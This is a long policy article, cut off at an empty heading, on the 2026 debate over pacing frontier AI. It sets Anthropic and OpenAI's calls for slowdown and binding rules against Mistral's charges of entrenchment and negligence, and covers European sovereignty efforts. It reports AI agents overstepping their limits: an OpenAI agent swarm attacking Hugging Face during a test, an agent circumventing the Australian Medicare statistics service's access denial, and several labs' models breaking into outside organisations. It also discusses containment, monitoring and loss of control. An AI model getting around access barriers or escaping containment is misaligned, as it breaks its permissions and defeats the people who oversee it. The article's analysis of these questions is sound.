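# Frontier AI safety rules in Europe and the United States, and the charge that safety talk serves competition

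## How the dispute began and who is in it

In September 2026 the heads of the two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower progress on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. European competitors, most prominently the French company Mistral, answered that the Americans were using talk of safety to protect their lead and cover their carelessness. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have to decide what to require of the companies that train these models, and how far to trust those companies' advice on the rules.

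The exchange began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026). By "pacing" he meant continuing to train models but slowing the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He immediately committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work permanently inside the company with access like an employee's. He noted that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture, which means that regulated firms shape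 the rules to serve themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, The Indian Express reported. Elon Musk, whose Grok models compete with both companies' products, posted that Amodei was right. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

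European developers responded within a week. Reuters reported on 18 September that they saw the call to slow down as an attempt by the leading developers to entrench themselves. On 29 September Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He also made clear that Mistral had no plans to slow down. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety standards.

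The dispute then ran on through the autumn:

- 29 September: President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside checks.
- 6 October: Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4. On 29 October it released the model for anyone to download.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing.
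- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after the largest initial public offering on record.
- 30 November: Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for a federal law. He also put off the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, a step that KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.
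- December: a personal blog, Tech Trenches, renewed the charge of self-interest. Its author argued in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay to investors in October, and that "the only new thing on November 30 is the ticker".

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American leaders, agreed on the need for limits but disagreed about who should set them. Diario TI reported in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that OpenAI proposed an agreement between laboratories, while Anthropic proposed a law.

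### The parties and their relative size

Anthropic, in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reports that they did so because they doubted OpenAI was on track to develop AI safely. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and remains Anthropic's closest competitor. Both are incumbents, firms that already lead their market.

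Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is an entrant, meaning a firm trying to catch up. It builds models and custom AI tools for businesses and governments, and its main selling point is digital sovereignty, the ability to use essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers or governments. Black Forest Labs, a German company that develops image-generating models, belongs to the same European camp.

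The dispute also involves two public authorities, the European Commission and the White House. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Union's rules for the largest AI models. It also has a financial stake in one of the competitors, Mistral. The Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the company's latest funding round, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, although the investment firm EQT manages the fund. The White House treats AI mainly as a race with China and has resisted binding rules, but it accepted the voluntary accord of September.

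The American companies are far larger than Mistral. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). It took in $16.3 billion of that in the first half of the year and more than that in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's profitability is less clear. Xinhua reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, while WGCU reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half. Most of the loss presumably comes from items that the adjusted measure excludes, so it is weak evidence of whether selling access to Claude is profitable.

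The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the close of its first trading day at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. It also reports that OpenAI's target valuation in its current funding round is $1.25 trillion before the new money. OpenAI's revenue is less certain because the company is private. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion a year, but in October one unnamed source told Reuters it was running at $50 billion a year.

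Mistral announced on 8 September that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, or about $25 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral called this the largest equity round that any European technology company had completed. Even by the lower figure for its value, Anthropic is worth about fifty times as much as Mistral, and its share offering raised more than three times Mistral's value.

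Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all have something to gain from the argument. Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. OpenAI expects to list its own shares as early as 2027. Mistral is looking for customers who are uneasy about relying on American suppliers, and doubts about those suppliers' safety practices help it find them.

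### Models, compute and open weights

The term "frontier model" has no fixed technical definition, because newer models keep surpassing the most advanced ones. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

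Mistral Large 4 gives an idea of the quantities. Mistral trained it from scratch for two months on about 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to the French report *Mistral AI publie les poids ouverts de son modèle «Large 4»* (2026). Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. Suppose that each processor sustains 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for that generation of chips. The total is then

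4,000 × 5.2 million × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is a rough estimate and could easily be off by a factor of two. It is a little above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model belongs to the category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This category is meant for the most capable general models, and their developers have extra duties. So the European rules probably matter to Mistral as well as to its American rivals.

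Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the gap in capability is harder to measure than the gap in money. *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026), published by Le Café du Geek, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral Large 4 as the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. That is an achievement for a company of Mistral's size, but the ranking excludes the two countries where its strongest competitors work. On the same firm's index of coding agents, the model ties with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Mistral reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the release. Most of the other published results are also Mistral's own. While raising capital to train his next generation of models, Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that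 those models would close it "very significantly".

Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model. Its weights, or parameters, are about a trillion numbers that were set in training and determine how it responds. Because its developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models closed and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, change the safeguards or shut off a customer.

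Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, sees this as an advantage because he thinks no company should depend on a supplier that can cut off its access overnight. Competitors reply that open models carry more risk, and the loss of control supports their argument because a developer cannot recall the copies if a dangerous ability is discovered after release. Mistral seems to accept part of this argument, since it offers the version of Large 4 it built for advanced cybersecurity work only to selected partners under contract.

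The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), whose duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei's September essay does not mention this. The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety, though some states, including California and New York, have their own laws.

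### Two charges, often confused

Mensch and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticize the American leaders for different things. Mensch's remark about negligence was about how his competitors run their systems. Sacks questioned why they want everyone to slow down, writing in a post, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic." Press coverage tends to treat the criticism as a single complaint. Constantin, for example, follows Mensch's remark with Sacks's post.

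The entrenchment charge is that leading firms promote safety rules because the rules would hold back their competitors. This is a claim about both the rules' effect and the firms' motive, and either part can be true without the other. A rule might well keep smaller firms out even though its backers sincerely fear what AI could do. The negligence charge, which doesn't depend on any theory about markets, is that talk of general AI danger draws attention away from particular firms' careless practices, such as broken test environments and weak monitoring.

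Either charge, entrenchment or evasion, could be true without the other. A company with a spotless safety record might support a law requiring every developer to pay for outside audits and resident evaluators. If those costs are about the same for everyone, a company with Anthropic's revenue would hardly notice them, but one the size of Mistral might. The law would then entrench the larger company, perhaps by design, even though no one had been negligent. Another company's agents might escape from a badly built test, and its chief executive might respond with speeches about the future of humanity. That could be plain evasion, but it would not have harmed any competitor.

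The two charges also call for different evidence and point to different remedies. The entrenchment charge depends on who would bear the cost of a given rule and what the companies have lobbied for, while the negligence charge depends on incidents and safeguards. Someone persuaded of entrenchment will want lighter rules, or rules that spare small firms, whereas someone persuaded of negligence has a reason to want closer supervision of the leading companies. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, comes close to wanting both. The Indian Express reports that he favours independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but opposes restrictions that would give the incumbents control of the frontier. Proving either charge would not show that the dangers are imaginary, since a self-interested warning can still be correct.

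Before Anthropic's listing, some investors worried about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). This is weak evidence against the entrenchment charge. Investors who saw regulation chiefly as protection for Anthropic should welcome it, but they may fear different rules from those Amodei proposes.

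Critics suspected AI companies of raising alarm for their own benefit long before the exchange of September 2026. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model about nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and critics have cited the episode ever since. The charge took its present form in 2023. That May, Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most capable AI models. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away the weights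 of its models at the time, which a licensing regime could have stopped.

The evidence for the negligence charge came between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. There was much less evidence for it in 2023, when chatbots mostly answered questions and seldom acted on other people's computers.

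## The European developers' charges of entrenchment and negligence

Mensch held his views on AI danger long before he could point to the incidents of summer 2026. Mistral released its first language model, Mistral 7B, in 2023, and critics soon pointed out that it would explain how to make a bomb, which ChatGPT and its rivals refused to do. "It was not a mistake," he told Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups. He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. By April 2024 he was calling the American fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, "very religious". "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI," he says in Hogg's *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (2024).

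### Mensch's argument through 2026

This year's quarrel began in February at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Amodei had recently published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay warning that AI could help people make biological weapons, escape human control and put millions out of work. At the summit, Altman suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that such warnings were mostly "distraction tactics".

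He said the extreme risks were still science fiction, and that talk of them distracted from the real danger, AI's influence on how people think and vote. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that he described ChatGPT and Grok as possible instruments of thought control and warned of an "information oligopoly" run by a few American companies. He found it revealing that the owners of these tools are the ones who talk about catastrophe.

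That charge is about changing the subject and has little to do with competition. Mensch made the entrenchment charge more directly to the broadcaster franceinfo. According to its headline, he denounced "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) meant to "solidify monopolies". PulseAugur's short summary, *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*, adds that he thinks the American firms called for regulation only after making extensive use of the world's data themselves.

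Mensch answered Amodei's September essay with "Don't pace." TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* supplies the reasoning he left out. A leading company can safely recommend caution, but every month of delay matters to a company that is behind, so a slowdown that applied equally to all companies would still preserve their current order.

Mensch made the negligence charge later, on 29 September, in the interview with CNBC. By then the American companies had disclosed their break-ins, and he spoke less about voters and more about engineering. He said that when a company gives AI agents a lot of tools, "they can go and do things that you do not expect". Constantin reports that Mensch wanted systems able to contain such agents and mentioned that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for theirs.

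In October he made these arguments together, again on France Inter. "The main risks we see today are a risk of concentration," he said (translated from the Spanish in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper). He warned that two or three companies could end up controlling a technology that produces much of the world's economic growth. He blamed the recent incidents on poor design and supervision and rejected the idea that the systems were acting independently of their developers. AI "is still software", he said, and it runs on physical machines that its operators can disconnect. He added that some large companies may have an incentive to stress the risks because alarm favours conditions that limit competition.

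Mensch's account of what safety talk hides has changed over the year, from political influence to carelessness to market power. Concentration was probably his worry throughout, though an unfriendly reader could say that he kept his conclusion and replaced the reasons. The same few firms make up both the oligopoly that shapes opinion and the one that captures economic growth, and the incidents gave him a better argument against them than he had in February.

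### Containment instead of a slowdown

Mensch accepts that the problem is real. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* reports his view that agents that have many tools and may act alone are hard to predict, so the people who run them need to monitor, contain and continually check them.

Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can access. An agent that collects statistics might get permission to read certain databases, but no passwords for anything else and no open connection to the internet. Monitoring means recording what the agent does as it works, comparing that with its assigned task, and stopping it if it departs from the task. Both can fail without anyone noticing when someone installs a better model or adds a tool, so the checks have to continue after the system goes into use. A company can do all of this while continuing to improve its models.

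TecnoAndroid illustrates the behaviour Mensch has in mind with an incident from June. An experimental OpenAI agent was gathering health statistics when the Australian government's Medicare statistics service denied it access to some of the data, and the agent found a way around the barrier. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, and the data were aggregate figures with no personal information. In Mensch's view, this was a failure of supervision because the agent had a route it shouldn't have had and nobody stopped it from taking it.

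The negligence charge is strong in cases like this. If a company could have prevented an intrusion with existing methods, a speech about humanity's future does change the subject. The company can fix the security flaw in its test environment at its own expense, whereas a general slowdown would also hold back firms that had no such flaw.

But the argument holds only if supervision can keep up with the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more money than Mistral to spend on containment, and their containment still failed. They may have been careless, as Mensch says, but containment may also get harder as models get better at finding ways out, which is the possibility Amodei's pacing is meant to address. Mensch and Amodei seem to agree on much of what companies need to build. They disagree about whether companies can build it without slowing down. A single break-in is consistent with either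 view, so better evidence would be whether break-ins continue after the companies fix the faults they know about.

Mensch's point about disconnecting the machines is also weaker for his own open-weight products than for his rivals' closed ones. Every downloaded copy has an operator who could shut it down, but that helps only if the operator notices the trouble and wants it to stop.

### Other European objections

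Mensch is the most vocal of the European critics, and the others don't all share his argument. Black Forest Labs objects to how legislators design rules, particularly their use of thresholds such as those based on training compute, and a different threshold might resolve its complaint. Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, worries about dependence on American technology, which would remain a problem even if every American laboratory were safe.

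France's finance minister questions whether the companies that ask for restraint are acting out of self-interest, which is close to Mensch's entrenchment charge. A German industry association instead doubts that the debate is relevant, perhaps a natural response in a country where most industrial firms use AI models and very few train them.

Clément Delangue, the French chief executive of Hugging Face, opposes Amodei's call to slow down but supports his proposal for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's agents attacked Delangue's company in July, so it is hard to accuse him of taking the incidents lightly. His position makes sense for someone who finds the charges of entrenchment and negligence both plausible, because an evaluator inside the laboratory might catch a badly isolated test without stopping competitors from catching up. He also has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since Hugging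 Face hosts models and benefits when developers keep producing new ones.

### Dependence and the June cut-off

Companies and public services are coming to rely on a small number of AI models. Whoever hosts a model can withdraw it, and the government of the host's country can order the host to do so. A country that relies on foreign models therefore gives a foreign government some power over its economy and administration, however friendly the two countries are now. This argument from dependence applies even if developers in San Francisco are careful and sincere.

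Mensch made this argument well before the dispute over pacing. At London Tech Week in 2025, he warned about American firms "having the keys" to their models. In May 2026, he told France's National Assembly that Europe had two years to build its own AI before it became permanently dependent.

He also told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, scan its software for weaknesses, because the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to undo. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he claimed in the same hearing that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same weaknesses. The second claim weakens the first, because if other models can do the job equally well, an army that started with Mythos could switch.

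In June the American government showed what he meant when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, probably partly because the order applied to foreign nationals rather than to users abroad. A company that sells access over the internet can tell roughly where its users are, but it seldom knows their nationality, and many foreign nationals live in the United States. Anthropic later restored access.

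A few days after the order, Mensch had a working lunch at the G7 summit in Evian with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* describes how quickly opinion shifted in Mensch's favour. The European Commission saw the cut-off as another reason for Europe to build up its "technological sovereignty". France pledged to give every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's models. Mensch compared AI to oil in the twentieth century and wrote that Mistral exists to keep it "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations".

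European governments were more careful. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that EU leaders did not intend to confront President Trump at Evian about the order, and that Brussels hoped for a "circle of trust" with Washington.

The cut-off is good evidence for the argument from dependence, because it shows that the US government can make an American company withdraw a model from allied countries at short notice. The government's reasons hardly matter here, since a hospital would lose its AI system whether or not they were good. But the cut-off does not support the entrenchment charge, because the government gave the order and Anthropic had to turn its customers away.

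What Europe should do about this is less clear. Mistral proposes open weights, because no foreign government can revoke a model that already runs on the customer's own computers. But Chinese developers also publish open weights, so the argument supports open models from any country. The German search engine Ecosia has stopped using Mistral's models because they didn't meet its needs. According to the Romanian site DC News, Ecosia's chief executive said that switching to Chinese models halved the company's costs and improved overall performance.

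Mensch replies that China, like the United States, may restrict AI exports. This is a fair point about later models. A copy that Ecosia had already downloaded would keep working under an export ban, but the next version might never arrive, and old models soon lose their value in such a fast-moving field. When asked whether companies should accept a worse price or performance for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch denied that they had to choose, though Ecosia evidently thought they did.

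Even with its own models, Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers for other technology. Mistral trained Large 4 on processors from Nvidia, an American company. According to a preparatory note for EU leaders, described in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), Europe relies on non-European suppliers for computing power, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software as well as for advanced models.

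### The quarrel over building frontier models

Mensch's most important opponent in Europe on this question has been Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, she said in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from her 2025 speech, which described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence".

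She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and printers across Western Europe mastered. She argued that the priority was to get AI into factories, hospitals, farms and power grids, even if others built the leading models. Figures she gave later in the autumn lend this some support. On average, 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. Finland presumably reached that level largely with foreign models, so other countries could close much of the gap without training a frontier model.

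She also took Amodei's side on the pace of development. She told the Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies had said it was time "to pace the frontier", and that she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. As Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) summarizes her reasoning, governments have no cause to be vaguer about the danger than the companies that build the systems. Her deepest difference with Mensch may be that she treats those companies' warnings as expert testimony, while he regards them as marketing.

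Von der Leyen's position on European models was less settled than the headlines suggested. According to the official text of her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she also said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans" and that Europe needs more computing power and its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security. In June, her Commission had chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open "frontier" model in all 24 official EU languages. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* puts the model's planned size at more than 400 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Mistral Large 4.

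Mensch answered in early November at a digital summit in Berlin. According to DC News, which drew on Politico, he called the idea that Europe could build something significant on top of AI without owning the underlying models "a complete trap". He argued that whoever controls the models and the computing power also controls the applications built on them. He did not object to industrial uses, and manufacturing is Mistral's largest market. The company works with the aircraft maker Airbus and with ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips. Mensch said Europe has the talent but lacks the capital and computing power, which he called a "balance sheet" problem.

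That same week, the German government had moved closer to Mensch's position by presenting a plan to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. The plan includes helping to set up at least three leading European AI laboratories by then. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said the strategy had to be European because national strategies are too small.

#### Dublin and Paris

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Mensch briefed them on competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke about AI's consequences for society and security. Nobody expected the meeting to produce decisions. *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, had announced it as an occasion for "open political discussion and strategic reflection".

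Von der Leyen told the leaders that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment. According to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), she included advanced AI models, chips and computing capacity in that sum. Her remarks were closer to Mensch's position than her September speech had been. Most of the money doesn't exist yet, as Arab 48 notes in *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026).

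The Commission's most concrete project is a set of seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, for which it hopes to raise about €30 billion from public and private sources, or 6% of the estimate. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* explains that the project has stalled because member states disagree about how much the EU's 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness. The Commission promised a financing proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium.

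In Paris on 2 December, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted eight companies, including Mistral, ASML, Airbus and Siemens, which committed to joint AI projects. In one, Mistral and ASML plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Von der Leyen, who also attended, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where the risk of dependence is greatest (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026).

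The announcements deserve some caution. The Élysée, the French president's office, says the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035 but didn't explain how it calculated this, and the companies' declaration gives no funding amounts, as InfoCom points out in *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026). Macron said the timelines and budgets were still open.

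On the same day France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives enough detail to judge its scale. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year on public machines. Mistral's training run for Large 4 makes a useful comparison:

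4,000 processors × about 1,440 hours (two months) ≈ 5.8 million processor-hours.

The public contribution would therefore cover about seventeen such runs a year, if the processors were comparable and EFAI could use enough of them at once. The launch document leaves both conditions open. EFAI also plans to spread its resources across several kinds of research, such as models that predict how physical scenes change, so it may never train a direct competitor to Claude or ChatGPT. One of its founding partners is AMD, an American chip maker.

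### Mistral's own interest

The obvious objection to Mensch is that he sells what he recommends. Mistral supplies the monitoring he tells companies to use on their agents, and it is the best-known alternative to the American models he tells governments to avoid. In June Mistral hired Brian Hall, a former marketing executive at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. The Next Web reports that Hall jokingly credited Anthropic and Washington with explaining Mistral's "interesting position".

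UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mistral expects revenue of at least €1 billion by the end of 2026. Its valuation rose from about €11.7 billion before the June cut-off to more than €21 billion in September. The cut-off may have contributed to the rise, but reports of talks at around €20 billion were circulating within days of it, so some of the increase was probably already under way.

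Mistral would benefit from the policies as well as from the publicity. In its policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it*, the company asks Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI" and to simplify its digital rules. ASML, Mistral's partner in the Paris computing project, is also one of its investors. Mensch told the 27 leaders in Dublin what European AI needs, and his company needs the same things. Mistral is also not fully independent. Mensch told the French inquiry that American investors hold just under 30% of the company because he couldn't raise enough European capital.

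None of this makes Mensch wrong, but it undercuts one of his arguments. In February he inferred from his rivals' market position that their warnings were calculated. Anyone who accepts that inference should apply it to Mensch too, which would mean disregarding both sides. It seems better to set motives aside and ask which of his claims other people can check. No one has to take Mistral's word that Washington can cut off European users, because it has publicly done so. Readers can consult the companies' own incident reports to see whether bad design and weak supervision caused the break-ins.

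His claim that loss of control is science fiction is harder to test, and it is the one most directly tied to his financial interest. Mistral sells agents to manufacturers and governments, who are more likely to buy them if they believe AI is "still software" that somebody can always switch off. He also lacks inside knowledge of the most capable American systems, which the case for worrying mostly depends on. Amodei has that knowledge, but he also has a financial interest.

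## The American laboratories' case for slowing down and for binding rules

Anthropic used to ask lawmakers for much less than it does now. In 2025, it endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier models, and praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier attempt. Little more than a year later, Amodei wanted Congress to let a federal agency stop a company from training a model. He made the case in three essays, published in June, September and November 2026.

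### From disclosure to mandatory testing

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked only for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that hardly matter can easily take up most of the effort. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's own rules. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence for better laws, so Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

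He thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview had ended this uncertainty by showing that the risk to cybersecurity was real, and he expected biological risks to follow. His new analogy was the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The June proposal would require tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run them. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four areas and to protect companies from political favouritism.

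This plan's weakness is its focus on release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a check before release would not necessarily have prevented that. A company can also do a lot with a model it never sells, including using it to build the next one.

### The argument for slowing down

The September essay addresses both problems. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies are using it to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thinks that if this continues unchecked, the models could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

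The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, which Amodei attributes to the agents' limited capabilities. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a slowdown would help now, though it made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

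This last step may be the most open to dispute. By Amodei's own comparison, safety researchers learned little until the models improved, which suggests that slower progress would also delay some of the evidence they need. He answers that researchers can still learn far more from current models than they have so far. That seems plausible for a delay of a year or two, but less so for a much longer one.

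Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He noted that some agreements between companies would need government support, which raises the question of an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because legislation is slow, he wanted the companies to begin setting voluntary standards in the meantime.

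### The five principles of the November essay

By 30 November Amodei was asking for a five-part law that would regulate AI companies' internal practices. It would apply only to frontier developers.

**Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and before release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the assessment would cover the model's alignment, the company's monitoring and its security. The company would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with its evaluators or regulators. The assessment would give the people who hold the other powers information to act on, but would not by itself stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

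**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. They would also try to breach the defences around the model's weights and the company's technical secrets. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release, as in the June proposal. It could now also block training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary, describes this added power as subject to a defined administrative process.

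Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators permanently. The evaluators would observe and report, and the government would keep the power to block.

**A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Work on alignment and security would probably be exempt.

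Suppose, for example, that a company produces a significantly more capable model every 180 days. Without a wait, each new model can help build its successor for the whole 180 days. With a 60-day wait it can help for two-thirds of that time, and with a 90-day wait for half. Older models would keep helping throughout, so the rule would weaken the feedback but not stop it. People would also have two or three months to study each new model before it helped build the next one.

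Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which in this example would leave the new model available 92% of the time. Amodei admits that this is much less than he wants the law to require. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic has approved the model for internal use. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on how a regulator defined safety work, because a better tool for monitoring a model's reasoning might also help engineers make the model more capable. A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

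Under the pacing proposal, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a company needs at each. It would block the training or use of any model that passed a threshold without the required measures. Amodei suggests giving this role to CAISSI, the AI safety body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The pacing rule overlaps with the testing rule, but the grounds for blocking are different. Under the testing rule, the government has to find an unacceptable risk in a particular model. Under the pacing rule, missing safeguards would be enough, even if the model presented no imminent danger. That would put much more of the burden of proof on the company.

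Amodei prefers this to a cap on training compute, and the advantage is fairly clear, since a cap would treat careful and careless developers alike. But a company can estimate compute in advance, while an agency blocking training based on capability would have to rely on forecasts or inspect the model partway through. Diario TI notes that Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

### Embedded evaluators and their independence

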